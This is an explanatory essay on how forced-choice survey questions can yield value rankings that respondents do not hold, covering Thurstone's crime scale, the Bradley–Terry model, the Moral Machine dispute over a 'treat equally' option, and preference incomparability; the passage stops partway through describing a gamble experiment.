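# How forced-choice questions produce value rankings that respondents do not hold

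## What is a forced-choice value ranking, and when is it spurious?

In a forced-choice question, the respondent must pick one of the listed options and cannot answer "equal", "it depends" or "neither". A forced-choice value ranking is an ordered list that researchers compute from many such picks. The list may rank crimes by seriousness or candidates for office by attractiveness. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare, it ranked human lives. Psychologists have made such lists since the 1920s. Political scientists and market researchers use them to study voters and buyers, and AI developers train language models on comparisons of the same kind.

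Forced-choice questions are attractive because comparing two things is easier than rating each one. Few people could rate the seriousness of forgery from 0 to 100, but most can decide whether it is worse than smuggling. However, respondents who find two options equally good, or impossible to compare, must also pick one, and in the data their pick looks exactly like a sincere preference. The analysis then produces a ranking whether or not any respondent holds one.

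### From a question to a ranked list

*The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, a 1927 paper by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, is an early example of forced choice. It measured how serious students thought nineteen offences were, from vagrancy to homicide. Thurstone paired each offence with every other and gave the resulting 171 pairs to 266 students at the University of Chicago, who underlined the more serious offence in each pair. Students who found two offences equally serious had to underline one anyway, "even if you have to make a sort of guess". No pair was left blank by more than five students.

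Thurstone then counted the answers for each pair. For example, 75.4% of students rated forgery as more serious than bootlegging, and 24.6% rated it as less serious. He used the bell curve to turn each percentage into a distance, reasoning that a 90–10 split indicates a wider gap in seriousness than a 55–45 split. A figure of 75.4% becomes a distance of about 0.69 units. Summing an offence's distances from all the others gave its position on the scale, and Thurstone set the zero at vagrancy, the least serious offence. All four sex offences ranked above all the property offences. The scale fit the original data fairly well. For example, it implied that 83% of students would rate seduction as worse than forgery, and 82% had done so.

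Rape came first on the finished scale and homicide second, yet 56% of the students had underlined homicide when the two were paired. The arithmetic is correct. An offence's position depends on its results against all eighteen others, and rape did better against the rest. Thurstone thought that unreliable data might explain the mismatch, and a 56–44 split among 266 people is at the edge of what chance produces. Still, anyone who saw only the published list would conclude that the students thought rape the worse crime, when most of them had picked homicide.

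### Preference, indifference and incomparability

A list like Thurstone's can describe a person's values only if she stands in a definite relation to each pair of options. She may prefer one option, as when she thinks tea is better than coffee. She may be indifferent, which means she thinks the two are equally good, as with two identical tins of tomatoes. Or the options may be incomparable for her, which means she does not think that either is better or that they are equally good. Someone torn between life as a violinist and life as a surgeon is often in this position.

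Indifference and incomparability feel alike, but adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes them. If one of the tins has a coin taped to it, the indifferent shopper takes that tin. If the surgeon's salary rises by a hundred euros a year, the torn person is still torn, so she can't have valued the two lives exactly equally.

Economic theory assumes that preferences have two further properties, for which the psychologist Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) gives the usual definitions. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent, so no two options are incomparable. Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. For example, someone who likes pears better than apples, and apples better than plums, should choose a pear over a plum. Choices that break this rule form a cycle,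 in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no ranked list can represent a cycle.

Forced-choice data always look complete because the instructions require an answer to every question. Thurstone's table has a number for every pair of offences, and would have had one even if half the students had thought the exercise meaningless.

### Random utility and the Bradley–Terry model

Most rankings of this kind now come from a close relative of Thurstone's method. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single number, its strength *s*, and derives the chance that one option beats another from the difference between their strengths:

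P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Here exp(x) means the number 2.718… raised to the power x. If A is one unit stronger than B, then exp(−1) is 0.37, so A's chance of winning is 1 / 1.37, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Researchers need to run the calculation in reverse. If A won 73% of its comparisons with B, the gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. With many options, a computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the observed picks most probable, and sorting the options by strength gives the ranking.

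The formula is based on an account of how people choose, which economists call random utility. Each option has a fixed underlying worth. At the moment of choice, random noise (a mood, a word that catches the eye) changes each worth, and the person takes whichever option has the higher total, as *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) describes. The shape of the noise determines which model results. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, the noise follows a bell curve and the result is Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of those stimuli, the noise usually follows a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the result is Bradley–Terry. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models give very similar answers in practice.

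Thurstone's mathematics came from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive properties such as heaviness or brightness. It became a theory of value when economists reinterpreted the perceived stimuli as levels of satisfaction, a step that *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) traces to around 1960. A physicist can check people's judgments of weight with a scale, but there is no such check for their judgments of how serious perjury is.

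The model also assumes transitivity. If A beats B 73% of the time (odds of 2.7 to 1) and B beats C equally often, the model multiplies the odds, so A must beat C 88% of the time (7.3 to 1). If respondents actually prefer C to A, the fitted strengths average out this conflict. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of methods for training language models on human comparisons, lists transitivity among the model's assumptions and adds that people violate it. The assumption matters in this training because a reward model, a program trained to grade AI outputs, uses the fitted strengths as its scores.

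### Why 73% does not measure importance

The formula measures a strength gap in units of noise, so the gap does not show how much people care. If people are offered a free choice between 100 dollars and 101 dollars, nearly all of them will take the 101. At 99% agreement the fitted gap is 4.6, which is very large for a difference of one dollar. If everyone agrees, the gap has no finite value, which is why Hamilton and colleagues assume that no group of options wins every comparison with the rest. Meanwhile, a choice between two patients who need the same kidney might split evenly and get a gap of zero.

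Nor does the percentage reveal who is behind it. Suppose that a hundred people each answer one question and 73 pick A. At least four quite different groups could have produced that figure:

| The hundred respondents | Picks for A | Likely answers if "equal" is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All lean faintly towards A and waver from one day to the next | about 73 | many may say "equal" |
| 73 care greatly for A, 27 care greatly for B | 73 | 73 for A, 27 for B |
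| 46 prefer A, 54 are indifferent and toss a coin | about 73 | 46 for A, 54 "equal" |
| All are indifferent, and 73 break the tie with the same rule of thumb | 73 | 100 "equal" |

The model assigns the same gap, about 1, in every row, even though the respondents in the last row have no real preferences. Those in the first two rows do, but a policy that suits a hundred people with a faint leaning might be a poor one where 27 people strongly object.

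If people without a preference pick at random, they don't change the order of the options. Their picks split evenly, which narrows the gap between the options, and a group made up entirely of such people correctly produces a tie. A false ranking appears when they break the tie in the same way. Slovic describes experiments from the 1970s in which participants adjusted options until they were equal in value, and later chose between them in a way that was not random.

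Thurstone saw part of this problem. The theory describes one person who judges the same pair repeatedly, with small fluctuations, but the data came from 266 people who each judged it once. Thurstone conceded that treating disagreement between people as fluctuation within one person was "a weak point in the argument". More data of the same kind would not have fixed it. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that when annotators (the people who compare AI outputs for training) have different preferences, pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify what each type of annotator wants. Identifying those preferences requires each annotator to rank at least three outputs.

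### What a conjoint experiment adds

A presidential candidate combines many attributes, such as age, religion and income, whereas each offence on a list is a single item. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two such combinations whose attributes are set at random, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each attribute matters. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) brought a version of the method into political science. In one of its experiments, American respondents each saw six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates and chose one from each pair. The candidates had eight attributes, six with six possible values and two with two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates.

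Nobody could rank that many profiles, so the researchers compared how often profiles with and without military service won. Because military service was assigned to profiles at random, they could attribute the difference to military service itself. They call this difference the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. They defended the forced choice by comparing it to voting, where people also have to settle on one candidate. They also asked respondents to rate each candidate from one to seven, which let them score two candidates equally.

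### Three tests for a spurious ranking

A ranking counts as spurious here if it disappears when respondents are allowed to decline to rank, if it changes when they are asked an equivalent question, or if they reject it when they see it.

In the **neutral-option test**, researchers ask the same question again with an added answer such as "equal" or "it depends". If most people still rank the values, and rank them the same way, the lack of a neutral option did not produce the original ranking. If most people choose the neutral option instead, the result is harder to interpret, because some of them mean it while others are tired or would rather not admit a preference.

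For the **equivalent-question test**, researchers ask for the same ranking in a different way and check whether the order changes. The psychologist Paul Slovic compares this to weighing objects. A pan balance, which shows the heavier of two objects, and a sliding scale, which weighs them one at a time, always put the objects in the same order. Procedure invariance is the principle that preferences should likewise keep the same order however people are asked about them, but they often don't. In an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein offered players two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell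 each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

Hidden indifference would be a natural explanation for the reversals, and the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to confirm it. They reran the experiment with many controls, including letting respondents answer "indifferent", and the reversals persisted. A ranking can therefore persist when respondents have a neutral option and still depend on the form of the question.

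The **endorsement test** is to show respondents the ranking and ask whether they accept it. Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, did something close to this with members of the West German public. They derived each participant's values on energy policy from a formal model and compared the results with the participant's intuitive judgments. The two conflicted substantially, and participants were eager to resolve the inconsistencies. This suggests that a first "no" may not be final, since a person who looks at the conflict may decide that the intuition was wrong. Shame can also produce a "no". An employer might sincerely disown a ranking of job applicants by accent, and the ranking would then misdescribe the employer's values even though it predicted whom the firm hires.

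The tests can give different results for the same ranking, as a study of Thurstone's own subject shows. Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, had eighty students judge all pairs of ten offences twice, once by forced choice and once by estimating how strongly one offence outweighed the other. The two sets of answers agreed very closely, and the resulting scale resembled Thurstone's. The ranking therefore clearly passes the equivalent-question test. But Borg's analysis of individuals showed that 69% of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups, who sorted the offences into sets that they treated as incomparable in seriousness. Many of these students would presumably have chosen a neutral option if offered one. Borg concluded that the scale describes a regularity of the population, which leaves open whether any given student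 held that ranking.

### Distorted or constructed?

There are two explanations for why a ranking fails a test. The older one is that the respondent had a definite preference all along and the question distorted it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want*, call a version of this view an article of faith among students of choice and attitudes, who assume that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questioning brings them out without adding anything. The rival explanation is that the respondent often had no definite preference and formed one while answering, based on whatever the question made prominent.

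Slovic opens with a joke about three baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used to illustrate three views of preference. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, as a person might report a body temperature, perhaps with some error. The second calls them as they are, the way people know their multiplication tables. The third says the pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic sides with the third, at least for decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about surgery, careers or protecting an environment. People may still have fixed preferences about tea and coffee, but they are less likely to have them on most of the questions that produce value rankings, since hardly anyone has practice trading one stranger's life against another's.

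The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If questions distort an existing ranking, researchers can ask in several ways, estimate the bias of each, and recover that ranking. If respondents construct their preferences as they answer, the casino players' choices are no more their real preferences than their prices are, and averaging the two recovers nothing. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who went further and suggested that people may have many goals with no common measure, so that their ordering of options is only partial and "there exists nothing to be maximized". Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that survey designers should work as architects who help respondents build a defensible view, rather than as archaeologists who uncover an existing one.

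Both explanations predict reversals, so reversals alone cannot settle the dispute. The best evidence for fixed preferences comes from a few later experiments, which finally eliminated reversals by putting people in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A defender of fixed preferences can argue that the market removed the errors. Someone on Slovic's side can reply that people who lose money each time they contradict themselves will learn to be consistent, whatever they wanted at the start.

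## What happens to a ranking of lives when respondents may answer "equal"?

In June 2016, a team led from the MIT Media Lab launched the Moral Machine, an online experiment about driverless cars. By the end of 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions on it. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used these decisions to compute how strongly people favour some lives over others. When two psychologists later asked similar questions but added "treat equally" as an answer, much of the ranking disappeared. The Moral Machine team disputed their conclusion, using its own data.

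### How the Moral Machine ranked lives

In every scenario the car's brakes have failed. Two pictures show what happens if the car stays on course and what happens if it swerves, and the user clicks on the outcome they prefer. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The user cannot answer that the car should treat the two groups alike or toss a coin, and anyone who refuses to choose has to leave the website.

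A session has thirteen scenarios. Each group has one to five characters from a set of twenty, which includes babies, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Twelve scenarios cover six comparisons, two for each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, fit against overweight, high status against low status, and women against men. Three other attributes vary at random throughout: whether a group is inside the car or on the road, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

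For each attribute, the researchers calculated how much more often users spared the groups that had it. The figure for age was 0.49, meaning users spared young groups 49 percentage points more often than old ones. Since one group was always younger than the other, users must have spared the younger one about 75% of the time. From strongest to weakest, users favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, young over old, legal crossers over jaywalkers, executives over homeless people, fit people over overweight people, women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, a split of about 53 to 47. When the researchers ranked single characters, the baby in a stroller came first, the cat came last, and the criminal ranked below the dog.

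Part of this order depends on how the website paired the groups. In the gender scenarios women always faced men, and in the species scenarios humans always faced pets, so similar groups were never compared. In the supplement to the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues expect that adding pairs of similar groups, with equal weight, would halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and gender and raise those of legality, position and swerving. Legality might then overtake age, although nobody's values would have changed.

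The picks are systematic. The effects barely changed with the order of the scenarios or the side of the screen on which an option appeared. The more a country resembled the United States culturally, the more its users chose like Americans (a correlation of 0.49). Users in countries with wider income gaps favoured executives over homeless people more strongly. The sample was self-selected, and most of the users who gave demographic details were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. But when the researchers reweighted the American users to match the country's population, the order of the effects stayed almost the same.

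Awad and colleagues presented the results as information for policymakers, though not as the final word. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed prohibiting any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues wrote that this "clearly clashes" with the public's preference for sparing the young, and warned of a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices children. Researchers still use the data as a record of what people want. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by their distance from the effects measured in people, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters with preferences learned from Moral Machine data.

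### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the question caused the clash, because a person who must choose between killing men and killing women cannot say that the car should ignore gender. For their first study, they recruited about 3,000 people in samples that roughly matched the American and British populations by age, gender and ethnicity. They excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, which left 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons.

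Each person saw one of two versions of the questions, chosen at random. Both versions had eight questions, one for each Moral Machine attribute except species. In the question about gender, the 1,129 people who saw the forced version had to choose between cars killing men to save women and cars killing women to save men. The other 1,223 people could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

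In the forced group, 87.7% chose to save women. In the group that could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so, which means at most 2.1% ranked the sexes. Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should have held similar views, so nearly all those who saved women when forced would have chosen equal treatment if they could. The forced choices did not cancel out because most of them favoured women.

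Bigman and Gray report that their forced group closely matched the Moral Machine's results, even though the questions were simpler and the sample was different. The ranking therefore appears under two kinds of forced choice but not when respondents get a neutral option. However, gender had only the third-smallest effect in the Moral Machine, which is hard to reconcile with the forced group's 87.7%. A likely reason is that Moral Machine users could choose between men and women based on who was jaywalking or whether the car had to swerve, while respondents in the forced group could use only gender.

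The exclusions could have inflated the equality figure. One attention check asked participants whether they'd had an option to treat people equally, so anyone who overlooked that option would have failed and been excluded. The effect can't have been large enough to matter for gender. If about 1,500 people started in the equality group, about 80% would still have chosen equality even if everyone excluded would have ranked one sex above the other.

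Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions. The exception was whether to save more people or fewer.

### Did the wording make "equal" too attractive?

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected in their 2020 reply to Bigman and Gray that the third option was too easy to choose. The first two options each name a group to kill, but the third omits the word "kill". They suggested that an equally accurate wording would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse.

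Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In their second study, the third option offered to 843 Americans was that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but on legality 53.1% now wanted to spare the law-abiding. Awad and colleagues compared the two studies and found that support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second on half the questions.

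In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), support for equality fell by 5 points on gender, from 97.9% to 92.6%, and by 16 on age, from 77.3% to 61.1%. Differences between the two studies' participants may explain some of the drop. The first study used population-matched samples from two countries, while the second recruited Americans with an average age of 35 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants weren't randomly assigned to a wording, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. If the wording caused the whole drop, its effect was large for age and legality but very small for gender.

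A respondent might also choose "equal" because it sounds decent. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier studies with nearly 2,000 people. Participants said that a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally, but that they would rather buy one that put the occupants first. These answers can be consistent, since a person can want a fair rule for everyone and an exception for themselves, but they are a reason not to treat "equal" as a prediction of what somebody will do.

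*Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) tested whether people still choose a neutral option when real money is at stake. Participants in a German laboratory earned about €8.70 each at a tedious task. Some of them then had to cancel either one person's earnings or two people's, or let a computer choose between these outcomes at random. When the losses were imaginary, 35% of 52 deciders chose the random draw, compared with 46% of 50 when the losses were real. The groups are too small to show that real stakes make the draw more popular, but there is no sign that they make it less popular. The deciders could not use the draw to avoid knowing whom they had harmed, because they had been told that they would learn the outcome.

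### Could Moral Machine users have ignored age?

Awad and colleagues also argued that users who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it in their own answers. Every scenario varied at least two attributes, so a user could always decide by another one. If millions of users had done this, the age effect would have vanished and age would have come last in the ranking.

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that people who do not want to rank lives will find a neutral way to choose. They may not, since people who would have chosen equal treatment on the gender question mostly picked women. Moral Machine users could ignore age, gender and everything else about the victims by keeping the car on course every time. If a tenth of users had done this and the rest had been evenly split, the effect of staying on course would have been 0.10. It was 0.06, so few users can have done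 this, unless others leaned towards swerving. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that users could not explicitly state a preference for equality.

### The slider data

The reply also reported data from the original experiment that the team had not analysed in the 2018 paper. After their thirteen decisions, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a user who valued both equally could place it in the middle. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave Awad and colleagues answers from 585,531 people.

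For species, number of lives, age and legality, the most common slider position was on the side that users had favoured in their picks. For gender, fitness, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course, it was the middle. Awad and colleagues saw a clear gap between picks and slider answers only for social status. Users had spared executives over homeless people in the scenarios, but on the slider they wanted to treat the two equally. The team concluded that the picks may well reveal an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

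They counted gender and fitness as agreement between the two methods, on the grounds that the picks had shown only weak preferences on those attributes. This favors the original ranking, because the 2018 paper had described the preferences for women and athletes as "weaker but clear", while a slider in the middle expresses no preference. On these two attributes, the slider results support Bigman and Gray.

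The sliders were also biased towards the original ranking, because they started at a rough estimate of each user's preference that the website had calculated from that user's own picks. People who adjust an answer from a given starting point tend to adjust it too little. A user who had spared the young in both age scenarios might have found the slider close to the baby, dragged it halfway back to the middle, and still counted as favouring the young. Depending on the attribute, between 190,862 and 581,496 users moved the slider, so for at least one attribute about two thirds left it where it was. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis for each attribute with only the users who had moved its slider, but the starting point could still have influenced those users.

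It is also unclear what the sliders measured. According to the 2018 paper, users reported how important each attribute had been in their decisions, but according to the reply, they expressed how important it *should* be. On the second reading, someone who had spared children and said so would appear to want cars to do the same.

The equality results are the most convincing part of the slider data. Users who had favoured executives had to drag the slider away from their own picks to treat executives and homeless people equally, and many evidently did. The age slider stayed on the side of the young, but this is weaker evidence because the design pushed it that way.

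### Which preferences survive?

In the table, "reworded" refers to Bigman and Gray's second study, in which the third option mentioned killing.

| Preference | Picks in the Moral Machine | Answers when "equal" was allowed (Bigman and Gray) | Most common slider position (Awad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | strong | not asked | favours humans |
| More lives over fewer | strong | "equal" was not the most common answer | favours more lives |
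| Young over old | strong | 77% equal, 61% when reworded | favours the young |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | strong | "equal" most common, but 53% spared the law-abiding when reworded | favours the law-abiding |
| High status over low | moderate | 85% equal when reworded | equal |
| Fit over overweight | weak | 89% equal when reworded | equal |
| Women over men | weak | 98% equal, 93% when reworded | equal |
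| Pedestrians over passengers | weak | "equal" most common | equal |
| Staying on course over swerving | weak | "equal" most common | equal |

The preferences about status, fitness and gender largely disappear when people can choose equal treatment. Two methods found that people mostly want cars to ignore these attributes, even though one made equality sound attractive and the other started users at their own picks, which could bias answers in opposite directions. Users rejected even the status preference, which had varied systematically with a country's income inequality. Bigman and Gray make the same point with a thought experiment. If the Moral Machine had asked people to choose between Black and white pedestrians, the combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not have meant that people want racist cars.

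The preference for saving more lives persists, but it is less widespread than the forced picks suggest. Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 389 Americans about an empty car that must kill either one pedestrian or two. When respondents could also choose a random draw, 67.6% saved the two and 30.6% chose the draw. No study here offered a worded "equal" option for humans and pets, but the sliders let users treat them equally, and users still favoured humans.

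Age and legality remain in dispute. Bigman and Gray's third study does not settle the question of age, because it tested age together with other personal features. They asked 993 Americans which of two driverless cars should be allowed on the road. One decided only by features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake and whether the car had to act. The other also considered age, gender and status. Respondents chose the first car 89.9% of the time, but someone who would spare children might still reject a car that also favours the rich.

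The third study also forced respondents to choose between two cars, with no neutral answer, and it gave the egalitarian result, so forcing people to choose does not by itself make them rank lives. Respondents could reject the ranking because one option was a policy of not ranking lives.

### Equal treatment or impartiality?

The answer "treat them equally" does not settle what a car should do when it must hit one of two people. Paulo and colleagues, who include Bigman from the 2020 studies, argue that most people who choose this answer want impartiality. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they define an impartial decision as one that a certain kind of consideration does not influence. A car that is impartial in this sense cannot choose by gender or age, but it still needs some other rule for choosing.

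The car could follow any of several impartial rules, such as choosing at random, alternating between staying on course and swerving, or never swerving. Not all of them treat people equally. Suppose a woman is standing in the car's path and a man is standing beside it. A coin toss gives them the same chance of survival, but a car that never swerves will certainly kill the woman, even though the rule ignores her gender.

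Tossing a coin and never swerving can also lead to different numbers of deaths. If one path leads to three people and the other to one, a coin toss gives the three the same chance of survival as the one. If staying on course would kill a mother and her child, and swerving either way would save one of them, a car that never swerves kills both. A sensible policy might be to rule out unnecessary deaths first and then toss a coin.

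Paulo and colleagues tested three of these rules in November 2023 with 102 participants. Each person answered nine questions about a car that must hit a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Two of the options were to kill one person or the other, and the third was a random choice, alternation or inaction, depending on the question. The alternation option had the car alternate between "killing the doctor" and "killing the homeless person", so it was as explicit about death as the other two, which removes much of the wording problem in Bigman and Gray's first study.

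Participants chose the impartial option 68% of the time. Inaction was the most popular impartial rule, at 76%, followed by random choice at 67% and alternation at 61%. Answers varied more with how the victims differed. Participants chose impartiality in 90% of answers about gender and 74% of those about status, but in only 41% of those about age, where the other 59% saved the child.

The gender and status rankings therefore depend on the lack of a neutral option. The result for age also depends heavily on how that option is worded. Support for age-blind cars was 77% when the third answer was "treat equally", 61% when it mentioned killing, and 41% when it specified a rule. The samples differ and the last one is small, so the wording may not explain the whole decline. Hardly anyone in the last study wanted to save the elderly person first, which suggests that the direction of the Moral Machine's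 age effect is real. But forced choices can't measure how many people would rather have a car that ignores age.

The popularity of inaction is surprising given the Moral Machine, in which staying on course was available in every scenario and had the smallest effect of all. People apparently choose differently in individual scenarios than they would if asked to set a rule. Inaction may also appeal because, as Paulo and colleagues note, it spares people from deliberately deciding to kill someone, which has little to do with impartiality. Random choice and alternation don't have that appeal, but most participants' answers favoured them too.

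Paulo and colleagues use the same distinction to reinterpret an experiment by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara. Participants were less outraged by cars that chose their victims at random than by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group. De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer randomness. Paulo and colleagues suggest instead that people accept a random choice because it does not depend on who the victims are.

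A respondent may answer "equal" without being indifferent. Suppose respondents who gave that answer then learn that one of the two potential victims regularly donates blood. An indifferent respondent would now save the donor, but one who thinks that cars must not weigh people's merits would still refuse to choose. That refusal reflects a firm view about how cars should decide, which a forced choice between two victims cannot record.

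## What do people do when they must choose without a preference?

Bigman and Gray found that 87.7% of people who were forced to choose saved women over men, while 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. It would be enough to produce both results if most people leaned slightly toward saving women but were reluctant to rank lives on that basis.

### How a faint lean becomes a large majority

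Suppose every respondent leans a little towards saving women, and call the strength of that lean *d*. As in random utility, noise strengthens or weakens the lean at the moment of answering. Respondents who may answer "equal" do so unless the total passes a threshold, *t*, in one direction or the other. Respondents who may not answer "equal" pick whichever side the total favours, however slightly. If the noise follows a bell curve, then:

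P(saves women when forced) = Φ(d)

P(answers "equal" when allowed) = Φ(t − d) − Φ(−t − d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x, and *d* and *t* are in standard deviations of the noise. A lean of 1.16 gives Φ(1.16) = 0.877, which matches the forced group. With the same lean, a threshold of 3.2 gives Φ(2.04) = 0.979, which matches the group that could choose equal treatment. The second term, Φ(−4.36), is less than 0.00001.

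With these numbers, the lean is a little over a third of the size needed for a respondent to rank the sexes. Seven in eight respondents still save women when forced to choose, because a forced answer shows only the sign of the total. The lean stays at 1.16 in the table, while the threshold varies.

| Threshold | Save women | "Equal" | Save men |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (forced choice) | 88% | not offered | 12% |
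| 1 | 56% | 42% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | under 1% |
| 3.2 | 2% | 98% | almost none |

Most people in one group would openly rank women above men, and hardly anyone in another would, yet both groups give the same forced answers. The Bradley–Terry model would estimate the gap between women and men at about 2 for both groups. More forced answers would make that estimate more precise but would not help estimate the threshold. Some extensions of the model estimate a threshold, but they need data that include ties.

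Wording may also affect the threshold. In the choice between men and women, 92.6% chose Bigman and Gray's third option when it mentioned killing. If the lean was still 1.16, the threshold had fallen from 3.2 to about 2.6. Less pleasant wording could well lower the threshold without changing anyone's view of men and women, though the two studies also had different participants.

Two adjustable numbers can always reproduce two percentages, so the fit shows that the two results are compatible but is no evidence that people answer this way. The "noise" could also be lasting differences between people, with some leaning strongly towards women and a few towards men. Respondents who lean neither way might also fall back on "women and children first" when they have to name someone.

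### What undecided people pick

When people must choose without a preference, the set of options can steer them toward one answer. Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson, in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), found that when shoppers may decline to choose, the products that lose share are mainly compromise options, such as the mid-priced camera of three, and options that are average in every respect. So some shoppers who pick the mid-priced camera in a forced choice would rather have bought none of the three. *Effect of incomplete information on the compromise effect* reports that shoppers are especially likely to prefer no choice to the compromise when they lack some product information.

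Most questions that produce value rankings have only two options, so respondents cannot choose a compromise. *Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies of what happens when researchers remove the neutral answer. Respondents shifted towards the option that was better on the more important attribute, and they became more averse to risk. This resembles the prominence effect, the general tendency of the most important attribute to sway choices. Because ambivalent people tended to shift in the same direction, a forced choice could turn a group of undecided people into a clear majority.

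### Indifferent or torn?

So far, everyone who answers "equal" has had nearly balanced feelings on a single scale. Some of them may instead find the options incomparable. The surgeon's salary that rises by a hundred euros without settling anything is an example of what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an older example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. In its general form, the argument has four steps:

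1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either, because anything better than A would then also be better than B.

Economists and psychologists applied this idea to preferences before philosophers applied it to value. R. Duncan Luce published the version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

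Critics mostly attack the first step. One career may be better, but the person doesn't know enough to see which. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, and the two careers may be a borderline case. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument can't distinguish this kind of vagueness from true incomparability. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She says that they are "on a par", a fourth relation, and uses Mozart and Michelangelo as her example. She considers a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and Chang doubts that any one small step could turn comparable into incomparable.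 She concludes that Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

Survey researchers don't need to settle this dispute, because on either view the torn respondent cannot sincerely say that one career is better.

Another, more ordinary explanation for the third step is that people overlook small differences. Suppose someone notices a difference between two jobs only if it is worth at least €50 a year to them, and that law is worth €40 less to them than music. They would notice a €60 raise in law, but it would put law only €20 ahead of music, too little for them to notice. They would seem torn between the two careers even though they value both on one scale. A raise of more than €100 rules this out, because law could have been at most €50 behind without their noticing, so it would now be noticeably ahead. People who are still torn after a raise of €1,000 must have some other difficulty,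 unless they judge whole careers far more coarsely than salaries, which is close to saying that careers are hard to compare.

A scale can represent indifference by giving two options the same strength, but it cannot represent the answers of someone who is torn between them. If law ties with music, and music ties with better-paid law, then law must tie with better-paid law, which is plainly false. Adding "equal" as an answer therefore does not help a torn person, who needs an answer such as "I don't know".

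### An experiment with both answers

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, recruited 639 Americans online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them. They also made the same fifty comparisons with only the first two answers available.

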